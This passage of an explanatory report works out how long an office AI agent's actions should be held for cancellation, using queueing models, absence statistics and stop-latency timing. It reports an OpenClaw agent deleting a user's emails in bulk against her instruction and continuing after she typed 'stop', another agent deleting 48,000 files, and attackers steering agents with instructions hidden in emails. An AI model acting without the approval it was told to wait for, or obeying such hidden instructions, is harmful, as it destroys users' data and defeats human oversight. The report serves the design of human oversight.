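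The remedy is to choose people and equipment that are unlikely to fail at the same time. Google's alerting system can page someone by email, text message, automated phone call or app, and on more than one device. Some of its teams back each other up, so a meeting that occupies one team needn't affect the other. But in Vrai's building, a second engineer down the hall would have had the same bad reception.

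The backup also has to be able to understand the notice and cancel the action. The bookkeeper may answer promptly but not know who Jo Marsh is, in which case he needs more time. He also needs his own cancel button.

### One supervisor and several agents

So far the company has had one agent. If it gets ten, the manager may be at her desk and still not respond in time, because she is busy with another agent's notice.

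Researchers who study how many robots one person can control have a simple way to estimate the limit. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich defined a robot's *neglect time* as how long it can go without attention before its performance drops too far. The *interaction time* is how long the person must spend with it to get it going properly again. The number of robots that one person can handle is the *fan-out*:

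fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose each agent works for 18 minutes between notices, and the manager takes 2 minutes to review each notice. While one agent works, she can review notices from nine others, so the fan-out is 18 ÷ 2 + 1 = 10.

This number is an upper limit because it assumes that the agents never need her at the same time and that she can switch between them instantly. Mary Cummings later extended the formula by counting the time a robot waits for attention as part of the interaction time. If each agent waits an average of 4 minutes for the manager, the fan-out falls to 18 ÷ (4 + 2) + 1 = 4.

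Experiments also suggest that people can supervise only a limited number of things well, even when they have time left. Cummings and colleagues describe a simulation in which people supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk missiles in flight, giving them only high-level instructions. Performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets came up quickly or slowly. Air traffic studies found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. The number 16 probably doesn't carry over to office agents, whose notices may take more or less thought than a missile does. But a company that plans to add agents should expect the supervisor's performance to decline at some point, and should test to find that point before reaching it.

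### Waiting in line for a review

The fan-out formula leaves out how long a notice waits when several arrive close together. A simple queue model can estimate this. It rests on these assumptions:

- notices arrive at random and independently of each other
- review times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 2 minutes, so most are short and a few are long
- one supervisor reviews the notices in order of arrival and does nothing else

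She can review an average of 30 notices an hour. If λ notices arrive each hour, she is busy for a share ρ = λ/30 of the time, and the average wait before she starts on a notice is

2 × ρ/(1 − ρ) minutes

At 15 notices an hour, ρ is 0.5 and the average wait is 2 minutes. The wait rises to 8 minutes at 24 notices an hour and 18 minutes at 27. At 30, she has no spare time to catch up after a busy spell, so the line grows without limit. The ten agents in the earlier example would reach that rate if each sent three notices an hour.

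The time until a review is *finished* matters more for a cancellation window. In this model, that time is also exponentially distributed, with a mean of 60/(30 − λ) minutes. Suppose the company starts with one agent and chooses a 7-minute delay, which is long enough for the manager to finish 96% of her reviews. It then buys more agents without changing the delay.

| Agents | Notices an hour | Average wait before review | Reviews finished within 7 minutes | Delay needed to finish 95% |
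|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 13 seconds | 96% | 7 minutes |
| 5 | 15 | 2 minutes | 83% | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 24 | 8 minutes | 50% | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 27 | 18 minutes | 30% | 60 minutes |

With eight agents, half of the actions go ahead before the manager has finished looking at them, even though she is no slower than she was with one agent and each agent behaves as it did before. Adding a ninth agent increases the number of notices by an eighth but more than doubles the average wait, because she has so little spare time left.

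The manager would do somewhat better than this if the system removed notices from her list as soon as their cancellation windows closed. In the model, she reviews every notice in turn, including those for actions she can no longer cancel.

The average wait also depends on how much the review times vary. If c is their standard deviation divided by their mean, the average wait is (1 + c²)/2 times the figure in the table. The figures in the table are for exponentially distributed review times, which have a c of 1. If every review took exactly 2 minutes, c would be 0 and the waits would be half as long. If the manager clears most notices in seconds but occasionally spends half an hour investigating one, c could easily be 2, and the average wait at 24 notices an hour would be 20 minutes rather than 8.

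Notices may also arrive in bursts. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a single pump failure led to hundreds of alarms and warnings in a very short time. According to Cummings and colleagues, the operators coped by concentrating on a few wrong explanations and ignoring information that didn't fit. A smaller burst could happen in an office if somebody renames a shared folder and all nine agents propose at once to fix their broken links. The company can reduce the number of notices by grouping related ones, as Google does with its alerts, aiming for about one per incident.

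The least realistic assumption is that the manager does nothing but review notices. If she can spend only half of each hour on reviews, she can handle at most 15 notices an hour, so even the five agents that looked manageable in the table would be too many.

She may also respond to a long line by reading faster. That would shorten the waits, but people judge less accurately under time pressure, so she might finish more reviews in time and still catch fewer harmful actions. The company would not see this from response times alone, so it should also use planted errors to measure her catch rate, both when she is busiest and on quiet afternoons.

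Adding a second reviewer cuts the average wait by much more than half. If two people share a single queue that receives 24 notices an hour, the average wait drops from 8 minutes to about 23 seconds. At 27 notices an hour, it drops from 18 minutes to about half a minute. Each person is busy less than half the time, so at least one of them is usually free when a new notice arrives.

The system can also set each delay according to the number of notices ahead of the new one. If there are none, the manager will finish 95% of reviews within 6 minutes. If there are four, she has five reviews to finish, which take 10 minutes on average and less than 18 minutes 95% of the time. Longer delays at busy times slow the agents down when they are producing the most work. They also give the manager a chance to catch up if each agent has to wait for its action before it can propose another.

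## What happens when nobody is available

A supervisor with a long queue gets to every notice eventually, though sometimes too late to cancel the action, so a few extra minutes of delay can help her a lot. They hardly help if she has gone home for the weekend and won't see the notice until Monday.

Now suppose that the office manager is unavailable for L hours in a row each day. The agent announces an action at a random moment, with a window of W hours, where W is shorter than L. The whole window falls inside her absence if it opens at least W hours before she comes back. It can do so during L − W hours of the day, so the chance is

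(L − W)/24

If a person sleeps 8 hours a day and the agent is equally likely to propose an action at any time, a 30-minute cancellation window will fall entirely within sleep for 7.5/24, or 31%, of actions. Doubling the window to an hour lowers this only to 29%.

The true figure is slightly higher, because a window that overlaps her day by only a minute doesn't give her time to respond. If she needs r hours, the chance that she has too little time is (L − W + 2r)/24. The formula includes r twice because the overlap can be too short at either end of her absence. With a response time of 10 minutes, the 31% becomes 33%.

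### The office week

The manager works from 9:00 to 17:00, Monday to Friday, and nobody expects her to check notices at home. Her week therefore has four absences of 16 hours, on the nights between working days, and one of 64 hours at the weekend. For a 30-minute window, the share of the week's 168 hours in which it can open and close without her is

(4 × 15.5 + 63.5)/168 = 75%

The same sum gives the figures for longer windows, leaving out any absence shorter than the window.

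| Window | Chance that it falls wholly outside her hours |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 75% |
| 8 hours | 52% |
| 16 hours | 29% |
| 24 hours | 24% |
| 48 hours | 10% |
| 64 hours | 0% |

Each additional hour of delay, up to 16 hours, takes 3 percentage points off the chance that the action runs before anyone is available to cancel it. After that, each hour takes off only 0.6 points, because the delay is already longer than any weeknight and only a weekend can outlast it.

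Even a 64-hour delay is slightly too short, because if it starts when she leaves on Friday, it ends just as she returns on Monday, before she has time to respond. If Monday is a public holiday, she is away for 88 hours, and if she takes two weeks off and nobody replaces her, the gap is 400 hours. No company would make an agent wait 400 hours before every email, so companies need another way to handle absences.

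### Harm outside working hours

These figures assume that harmful actions are equally likely at every hour, but attacks on companies are not. Sophos (2026), a British security company, examined 661 incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Attackers launched 88% of their ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and carried out 79% of their data theft outside business hours. Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026) links the timing to reduced staffing, which makes it less likely that somebody will interrupt an attack.

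The 88% is high partly because most of the week is outside business hours. An earlier Sophos report defined business hours as 8:00 to 18:00 on weekdays, which is 50 of the week's 168 hours. If attacks were spread evenly through the week, about 70% would fall outside those hours. Using that definition, ransomware launches were about three times as frequent per hour outside business hours as during them. For data theft, the ratio was about 1.6.

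The share of ransomware attacks that happen outside business hours is fairly stable. The earlier report put it at 90%, and News in the Channel's *Sophos Research* puts it at 83% for 2024.

Suppose a company's supervisor works those 50 hours. If harmful actions were spread evenly through the week, 31% of 30-minute windows would overlap her hours. If they followed the ransomware pattern, only 14% would. A 24-hour window would overlap her hours more often, but not for actions announced between 18:00 on Friday and 8:00 on Sunday. In the earlier Sophos report, 43% of ransomware attacks came on a Friday or Saturday, compared with the 29% expected if attacks were spread evenly through the week.

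The incidents aren't a random sample of attacks. Staff may have stopped some daytime attacks so early that nobody called in investigators, which would make the night-time share look too high. Some attacks may also have happened at night only because the attackers live in another time zone.

If the agent works around the clock, it is reasonable to assume that accidental mistakes, such as confusing Jo March with Jo Marsh, are spread evenly over time. But somebody who manipulates the agent by hiding instructions in an email can choose when to send it. A company worried about manipulation should therefore plan for most of the harmful actions to happen when the office is empty.

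### How often agents run with nobody there

Agents now work through the night. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started a coding agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. Anthropic published the article on its site to promote auto mode, its automated check on actions, so the article features satisfied customers. It also reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

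Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has broader data from before that change. It measured *turns*. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell back somewhat, so even the longest turns were mostly shorter than a lunch break.

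Users who had completed 750 sessions also let the agent run without any manual approval more often, in over 40% of sessions compared with about 20% for new users. But experienced users interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Many of them were evidently still watching, so someone may be present even when the agent runs without approvals.

Anthropic also had a model classify nearly a million *tool calls*, such as running a command or sending a message. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The model had access to only part of each customer's system, and a person counted as involved may still be asleep and unable to cancel an action.

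Only 0.8% of the tool calls in the sample can't be undone, so few would need to be delayed. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls overnight would leave about eight for the manager to review the next morning, which would take her 16 minutes at two minutes each. The other 992 needn't wait for her. The share would probably be higher for an agent that mostly sends email, since almost half of the calls in the sample came from software engineering.

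Some people in Vorwerck's article already divide the work this way. Zhou's agent left him code changes to look at in the morning, and he reviews its comments on other people's code before they go out. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.

### Six ways to treat the same notice

Suppose the agent is ready at 2:00 on Saturday to email the customer list to Jo Marsh after a 30-minute delay. The company could handle the manager's absence in several ways.

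| Rule | When the email leaves if nobody cancels | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The delay runs on clock time | 2:30 on Saturday | Nobody sees the notice |
| Only attended time counts | 9:30 on Monday | The timetable is wrong |
| Windows open only in working hours | 9:30 on Monday | An urgent action has to wait |
| The agent pauses when she leaves | It stopped on Friday and has announced nothing | She is at her screen but not watching |
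| Somebody is always on duty | 2:30 on Saturday | The person on duty doesn't know who Jo Marsh is |
| The window opens once somebody confirms being there | 30 minutes after the confirmation | She confirms, then takes a phone call |

### Counting only attended time

*Attended time* is the hours in which a supervisor is available. If the delay counts only those hours, a 30-minute delay that begins at 16:50 on Friday runs for 10 minutes that afternoon and 20 minutes on Monday morning, so the action happens at 9:20 on Monday.

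Counting the delay only in working hours makes the wait much longer. For an agent that announces actions at random times all week, a 30-minute delay lasts about 16 hours on average. This method also needs an accurate timetable. If the timetable doesn't list Monday as a holiday, an email held over the weekend goes out at 9:30 that morning, when nobody is in the office to cancel it.

When the clock restarts, the manager may have more notices than she can review in time. If the agent announces one action an hour, 64 notices are waiting on Monday morning, all with 30 minutes left. At two minutes each, she can review 15. The other 49 actions go ahead without review, even though she is at her desk. To prevent this, the system should open the cancellation windows one at a time, or start each clock only when she reaches that notice.

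The company could instead open cancellation windows only during working hours, and no later than 16:30. This keeps a window from running over a night or weekend, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember on Monday what she was checking on Friday.

An essay on tianpan.co proposes a similar gate for a different reason. In its example, a support agent correctly refunded a duplicate charge and emailed the customer at 3:14 a.m. The customer assumed somebody had stolen their card and opened a fraud case with the bank before anyone at the company was awake to explain.

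The essay's solution is to let the agent read, analyse and draft all night, but have it wait until a suitable hour before taking any action that would draw a person's attention. Ordinary code looks up the time zone, the holidays and who is on call. The system also stores each delayed action so that it survives a crash.

According to the essay, holding every action until morning is dangerous because a security incident or a payment failure can't wait. In its scheme, the agent therefore labels each action as critical, same-day or routine and gives a reason. It carries out critical actions immediately, at any hour.

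Letting the agent judge which actions are urgent makes sense for a late-night email to a customer, but it is weak protection against a harmful action. An agent that has misunderstood its task may also misjudge the urgency, and an attacker who can make it email out the customer list can also make it label that email urgent. It would be safer for the company to decide in advance which kinds of action count as urgent.

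### Pausing when the person leaves

OpenAI tried a stricter rule in Operator, an agent that used a web browser for its user. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), the agent had a *watch mode* for sites where mistakes could be serious, such as email. In this mode, the agent paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume it on returning.

When OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 typical tasks, the agent made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Five of these were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient. OpenAI then trained the agent to ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. Watch mode gave the user a chance to catch some of the actions it failed to ask about.

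OpenAI kept watch mode in its next agent. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that once the agent entered a sensitive place, such as a logged-in bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task, though OpenAI might revisit that decision. OpenAI's Atlas browser had a similar rule for places such as financial institutions' sites (*Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*).

The rule was inconvenient for the reporter in Ars Technica's *We let OpenAI’s “Agent Mode” surf the web for us*, who asked Atlas to collect contact details from a week of emails. Atlas would work only while the tab was in view, which "kind of ruined the point" because the reporter had wanted to do something else in the meantime. Willison objected that the main defence against hidden malicious instructions seemed to be a user who watched carefully the whole time. An active user with the right tab open may still not be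 paying attention.

None of the three products is still available. OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page now directs users to its successor, ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working.

The successor takes nearly the opposite approach. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that a task can continue after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone. The agent stops when it needs information or a login, and it asks for confirmation before a step that is hard to reverse or commits the user to something, such as a payment. The guide describes no watch mode. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you and with you* (2026), OpenAI promotes the product as able to keep working on a project for hours.

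OpenAI has in effect switched from checking on the person to pausing particular actions. This is probably better for long jobs, since most steps don't need someone watching, but it works only if the agent recognises the steps that do. ChatGPT agent did this well in the clearest cases, asking before 99.9% of high-stakes messages and every financial transaction in OpenAI's tests. Its overall rate of asking was 91%, which OpenAI considers an underestimate.

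### Somebody on duty, or proof that somebody is there

A company that can't let its agent pause can keep a person on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40, so this takes about 4.2 employees, and more to cover holidays. That many people would make no sense for a single office agent, but it is reasonable for a bank that runs hundreds of agents.

A small company could hire an outside monitoring service. Sophos, which sells round-the-clock monitoring, recommends it. An outside analyst could spot ransomware at 2:00 on Saturday but wouldn't know whether Jo Marsh should have the customer list. For actions like that, the company needs one of its own people on call, with a backup in case that person doesn't answer.

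Another option is to require someone to confirm that they are there. Many trains have a handle or pedal that the driver must keep pressing, and the train brakes if the driver lets go. An agent's system could likewise ask the manager to press "I'm here" before any cancellation window opens. Unlike with an approval prompt, she isn't agreeing to anything, and one press can cover several notices.

A person's confirmation that she is available should expire fairly quickly. If it lasts an hour and she leaves five minutes after giving it, a 30-minute cancellation window can still open and close while she is away. This can't happen if the confirmation lasts no longer than the window and the countdown stops when the confirmation expires.

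An unlocked computer is very weak evidence that the person who can cancel the action is available. A moving mouse shows that somebody is at the desk, but it may be someone else. An opened notice is better evidence, though it doesn't show that the person has understood it.

### When the window closes without an answer

An *expiry rule* determines whether the system carries out the action, cancels it or keeps holding it when the window closes without an answer. Carrying it out lets the agent keep working and requires the manager to act only when something is wrong. But if she was away, her silence is not evidence that she approved.

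Suppose that 10% of the actions the agent delays are harmful, and that the manager cancels 80% of the harmful ones when she is present. She never cancels a harmless one. If she was certainly there and didn't object, the chance that the action is harmful falls to

0.1 × 0.2/(0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%

If she was definitely away, the chance is still 10%. If she is there for only a quarter of the windows and the system can't tell which, her silence lowers it only to 8.2%. If a company treats silence as approval around the clock, most of the agent's actions go ahead without anyone having reviewed them.

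Liu (2026), in *LERA*, objects to systems that act unless somebody interrupts, which Liu calls "Default-Execute". Liu proposes "Default-Block" instead, in which nothing happens until somebody or something has judged that it should. One part of the design forms the judgement, and a separate gate blocks every route to execution until it receives that judgement. Liu compares the gate to a circuit breaker, which carries no current until it is closed.

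Liu is partly concerned about accountability. If the agent sends the customer list at 2:30 on Saturday because nobody objected, then nobody at the company decided to send it. Under Default-Block, somebody has always made a decision they can be held accountable for.

The decision may still be bad. Liu deliberately sets aside whether the judgement is correct, and a reflexive "yes" allows the action just as a careful one does. If the agent never acts without a reply, the enforced delay is an approval prompt with a deadline, and people can click through it as readily as most of Anthropic's testers did.

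Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, gives a more detailed design for a gate between an agent and its tools. The gate puts each proposed action into a standard form, checks it against the company's rules and the current state of the system, and returns one of three answers:

- PERMIT, and the action goes ahead
- DENY, and it doesn't
- DEFER, and it waits for a person's answer, new information or the end of a time limit

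If the gate fails or times out, it denies the action by default. In a test on one computer, all 200 timeouts and emergency stops ended in a denial or a further wait. This shows that the software followed its rule, but the test didn't measure how often people answered in time.

Fatmi's most useful idea for long absences is that the gate checks an action again after a person approves it, treating the approval as one more fact about the system. Suppose the agent proposes an email on Friday, the owner bans emails to that address on Saturday, and the manager, unaware of the ban, approves the email on Monday. The gate would still stop it. A permission can also have an end date, after which the gate must check again. Any company that holds actions overnight needs something similar, because an action that made sense when the agent proposed it may be wrong by the time someone approves it.

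Blocking an action when nobody answers can prevent harm, but it can also cause it. Suppose that at 2:00 on Saturday the agent discovers that a stranger is using a stolen password to access the customer list, and proposes to lock the account. If the system waits for the manager, the stranger keeps that access for another 55 hours. Even one weeknight can be too long. Sophos reports that attackers typically take 3.4 hours to get from their first break-in to the server that controls a company's accounts.

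The right rule therefore depends on the action. Let q be the chance that the action is harmful, H the cost if a harmful one goes ahead, and C the cost of holding a good one until somebody returns. If nobody is there, the system should carry out the action when

qH < (1 − q)C

The following figures are invented.

| Action | q | H | C | Expected cost of going ahead | Expected cost of holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
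| Reply to an existing client | 1% | $100 | $20 | $1 | $20 |
| Send the customer list to a new address | 1% | $50,000 | $20 | $500 | $20 |
| Lock an account that is leaking data | 10% | $500 | $40,000 | $50 | $36,000 |

The company should let the reply go out and hold the customer list. Sending the list when nobody responds would be worth it only if fewer than about one in 2,500 such emails were harmful. Locking the account is worth it even though the agent is ten times as likely to be wrong, because the manager can unlock it on Monday.

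The company can only estimate these two costs, but rough estimates are usually enough because the costs often differ by a factor of ten or more. The company should also estimate them for each kind of action before the agent proposes anything. LERA allows this, because a rule as well as a person can contribute to the judgement that opens the gate.

A product can also have different rules for different unanswered requests. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before purchases, but it could sometimes continue on its own when it requested feedback and got none, according to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, which MIT hosts.

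If the manager doesn't respond to a delayed action, the office agent's system could carry it out only if she has shown that she is there, and otherwise hold it until she returns. A short list of exceptions, including locking an account, would go ahead after 30 minutes at any hour. If the agent needs to send an email at night that is neither urgent nor clearly safe, it can save it as a draft for the manager to send or delete with one click on Monday.

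## Making a cancellation take effect in time

A supervisor can read the notice and decide to cancel but still fail to stop the agent. Her command may arrive too late, or go to a part of the system that can't stop it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, couldn't use her phone to stop an agent.

### The emptying inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Yue ran it on a Mac mini. It had handled a small test inbox well for weeks, so she gave it her real one. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed.

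According to her posts, which Willison reproduced, the real inbox was big enough to trigger *compaction*, in which the program replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. The summary left out her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk.

At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, so she ran to the Mac mini. It stopped only when she killed all the processes on the computer, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. (She may have recovered most of them, since archiving deletes nothing and Gmail normally keeps trashed emails for 30 days.)

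By 6:00 Yue had noticed something odd, and by 6:01 she had decided to stop the agent. Her orders then had no effect for at least a minute, plus the time it took her to reach the computer. A faster reaction would have saved some emails, but the main problem was that the agent didn't stop when she told it to.

OpenClaw had a working stop command. Ordinary program code, not the AI model, checked each incoming message for it. A later code change, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, shows that this code had recognised only "/stop" and six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The word had to be the whole message, and PC Gamer noticed that Yue never sent "stop" by itself.

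OpenClaw therefore handled her messages as ordinary conversation for the model. According to OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (2026), a January description of the program, the default was to hold such messages until the current job ended. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes the agent as ignoring her commands, but if Yue was using that default, the model hadn't received them.

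PC Gamer also raised the possibility that the story wasn't real. The developers soon added her last two phrases to the list, which shows that the flaw existed either way. They then added "Do not do that" in OpenClaw (2026), a test release from the same week.

The list still includes only exact phrases, and "stop deleting my emails" isn't one of them. Someone in a panic is unlikely to remember which phrases work. A button avoids this problem. OpenClaw's web control panel already had one, but Yue was using a chat app on her phone.

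### From the decision to the block

*Stop latency* is the time from a person's cancel command until the action can no longer happen. It should include the time the person takes to give the command, because the countdown keeps running while they look for the button.

The office manager needed 2 seconds at her desk. Suppose instead that she gets the notice about Jo Marsh on her phone while she is in the corridor. The delay is 45 seconds, and she decides to cancel 25 seconds after the notice was sent. The times are invented.

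| Step | Seconds it takes | Seconds since the notice |
|---|---|---|
| She unlocks the phone and opens the app | 4 | 29 |
| She signs in, because the app has logged her out | 12 | 41 |
| She finds the notice and taps "cancel" | 3 | 44 |
| The command reaches the company's server | 2 | 46 |
| The server blocks the email | 1 | 47 |

Her stop latency is 22 seconds. The email went out at 45 seconds, so the block came 2 seconds too late, even though her phone still showed one second left on the countdown when she tapped.

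Signing in took more than half of that time. A company can usually ask for less proof of identity to cancel an action than to approve one, because a stranger who cancels an email only delays it. With a cancel button that worked on the locked phone, the server would have blocked the email at 31 seconds. Protective actions are an exception. If the agent is about to lock an account that is leaking data, a thief with the manager's phone shouldn't be able to cancel the lock.

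Stop latency allows more damage when the agent repeats an action quickly. ClawBeat's *'I broke something'* (2026), a summary of a TechRadar report, describes a coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, or roughly 480 a second. At that rate, the agent would delete more than 10,000 files during a stop latency of 22 seconds. Limiting it to 10 deletions a second would reduce that to 220.

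### Stopping the model or holding the action

A supervisor's message to stop takes effect only after the model receives it, understands it and complies. Commands the model has already issued keep running in the meantime. Under the default described in OpenClaw's *Command queue* (July 2026), an ordinary message reaches the model as soon as its current tool calls finish, which is faster than under the January default. But if the current call is a loop that deletes a thousand emails, the message arrives only after all of them have been deleted.

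A hold works even if the model forgets an instruction or misreads a message. The email stays on a server that controls the mail account until the server releases it, and the agent has no password to send it another way.

Yue's agent apologised and added a weaker safeguard, a rule in its memory file to show its plan and get approval before acting. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that this file survives compaction. The agent is less likely to lose the rule as a result, but nothing makes the model follow it.

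Killing the whole program worked for Yue because she was close enough to run to the computer. Doing so now may only pause the job, because eligible interrupted tasks resume after a restart, according to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) for a September version.

### A cancellation in the last second

Suppose the manager's command travels faster and reaches the server at exactly 45 seconds. The mail program checked for a cancellation a tenth of a second earlier and found none. The server records her cancellation and her phone shows "Cancelled", so she believes she stopped the email. But a tenth of a second after her command arrives, the mail program sends the email with the customer list.

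The remedy is to keep one authoritative record for each action, which starts as "held" and can change only once, to either "cancelled" or "released". The server checks that the record is still "held" and changes it in a single step that nothing can interrupt, called an atomic operation. The mail program has to change the record to "released" before it sends anything, so it can't send if the record is already "cancelled". If the manager's cancellation reaches the server after the release, her phone shows that she was too late.

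The server's clock has to set the cut-off, because phone clocks can be wrong and a cancellation that left the phone in time can't recall an email that has already gone. The company can allow for the time a cancellation takes to reach the server by ending the visible countdown a few seconds early. If the countdown ends at 45 seconds but the server holds the email until 48, the manager can tap at 44 and still stop the email when the cancellation arrives at 47.

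Her phone should show "Cancelling" until the server responds, and then show whether the cancellation worked. If she sees that the list was sent anyway, she can ring Jo Marsh and ask her to delete it.

The server may also have no record of whether the email was sent, for example if it hands the email to an outside mail service and loses the connection before it gets a reply. *“Canceled” Doesn’t Mean It Didn’t Happen* (Bartak, 2026) recommends keeping the status as uncertain, checking with the mail service and blocking any automatic resend. Otherwise, a program that treats a missing reply as a failure might send the email twice.

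Bartak also treats restoring what an agent has changed as separate from cancelling, with its own dangers. Suppose the agent overwrites a price list on Friday and the bookkeeper corrects it on Monday. If the manager then restores Thursday's version, she erases the bookkeeper's corrections. The software should check for later changes at the moment it writes the old version back.

### The rest of the chain

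Cancelling the email may not stop the rest of the agent's plan. The agent may have queued a second message with a link to the same list, or asked another agent to upload the file. It may also mistake the cancellation for a technical fault and try to send the list another way.

The manager therefore needs two buttons, one that cancels this email and one that stops the whole job. The second has to cancel every queued step and stop every agent that the first agent started. OpenClaw's "/stop" command does much of this. It ends the current run, clears the follow-ups queued in that conversation, stops any sub-agents that the run started and reports how many it stopped.

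When a user stops a whole conversation, OpenClaw cancels the queued work before the active run. If it cancelled the active run first, the next queued job could start before the stop was complete.

Stopping programs that the agent has left running in the background requires a separate command. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, the user should ask the agent to kill them, which again relies on the model.

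A manager can put a hold on a chain of agents without finding every agent in it. Suppose each action carries its job's number, and every agent working on that job has to use the same number. Once the manager stops job 212, the server refuses every action with that number. A forgotten sub-agent could keep drafting emails, but the server would not send them.

The hold covers only actions that pass through the server. Some jobs also shouldn't be interrupted at an arbitrary point. If the agent is moving a database, the safest place to stop may be after it has copied a table and before it deletes the original.

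### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. It doesn't specify how many seconds the halt may take or how long a person has to decide whether to halt the system.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. That law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

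Many office agents will fall outside it even then. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent's legal category depends on what it does and whom it affects. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, but one that answers customers' questions generally isn't, unless it plays a part in decisions about credit or insurance. The office manager's agent probably isn't high-risk either, if it only handles correspondence.

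Technical standards could be more specific than the EU AI Act, but in early 2026 the standard on human oversight was still a confidential draft, and the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance on agents.

### Practising the stop

A company can measure its own stop latency with a drill:

1. The system announces a harmless action, such as an email to a test mailbox, with a delay long enough for the slowest attempt.
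2. A colleague gives a signal and starts the clock, and the manager cancels the action.
3. The clock stops when the server's record changes to "cancelled", and the colleague checks later that the mailbox is still empty.

The manager knows in advance that she has to cancel, so the drill times only the stop and doesn't replace planted errors.

The person who would cancel the action should run the drill on the device she would have with her, in the state it would be in. For the manager, that means a locked phone on mobile data, in the corridor, with the app logged out. A drill at her desk would have measured 2 seconds instead of 22. Yue learned from her weeks with the test inbox that the agent could sort email, but she may never have had a reason to stop it during that time.

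A few successful drills are weak evidence that the stop works. If it failed 14% of the time, a set of 20 drills would still have about a 5% chance of showing no failures. People can't practise thousands of times, but software can test everything that happens after the tap. It can repeatedly send cancellations within a tenth of a second of the cut-off and check each time that the status on the phone matches what arrived in the mailbox.

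The company should also stop a job that has several queued steps and a second agent, restart the server, and see whether anything goes out in the next hour. It should repeat the drills after software updates, because stop commands can change. In February, "wait" was one of the six words that stopped OpenClaw, but by September it was no longer on the published list.

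## Calculating how long the delay should be

A supervisor stops a harmful action only if she is available, recognises that it is harmful and finishes cancelling it in time. For a window of W seconds, the catch rate is the product of three numbers:

C(W) = a(W) × d × F(W)

- a(W) is the chance that somebody is available during the window.
- d is the chance that an available supervisor recognises the action as bad.
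- F(W) is the share of successful responses that take W seconds or less, where a successful response is one that would stop the action if the window were long enough.

Suppose that the office manager is available for 70% of harmful actions, whatever the length of the window, and recognises 60% of those. The 60% is generous, since Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The times of her successful responses follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 40 seconds. The standard deviation of their logarithms, s, is 1, so about two thirds of the times are between 15 and 109 seconds. Then F(W) = Φ(ln(W/40)/s), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

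| Delay | Successful responses finished in time | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 39% | 16% |
| 60 seconds | 66% | 28% |
| 2 minutes | 86% | 36% |
| 207 seconds | 95% | 40% |
| 10 minutes | 99.7% | 42% |

However long the delay, a person can catch at most 42% of the harmful actions, because 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Increasing the delay from 30 seconds to 207 lets them catch about 24 more in every 100, but increasing it further to an hour adds only 2 more. In practice a(W) also rises a little, because a person who is away is more likely to return before a longer window ends.

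### From a target to a length

To find the delay for a chosen catch rate, divide the target by a × d. The result is the share of successful responses that the window must include. If z is the point on the standard normal curve with that share below it, the delay is

W = median × e^(s × z)

For a target of 35%, the share is 0.35/0.42, or 83%. That makes z about 0.97 and the delay 105 seconds.

For a target of 50%, the share would have to be 119%, so no delay is long enough. The company has to improve recognition or availability first. If a clearer notice raised recognition from 60% to 90%, a delay of 91 seconds would reach the target. If a backup supervisor instead raised availability from 70% to 95%, the delay would have to be 128 seconds. With both improvements, 50 seconds would be enough.

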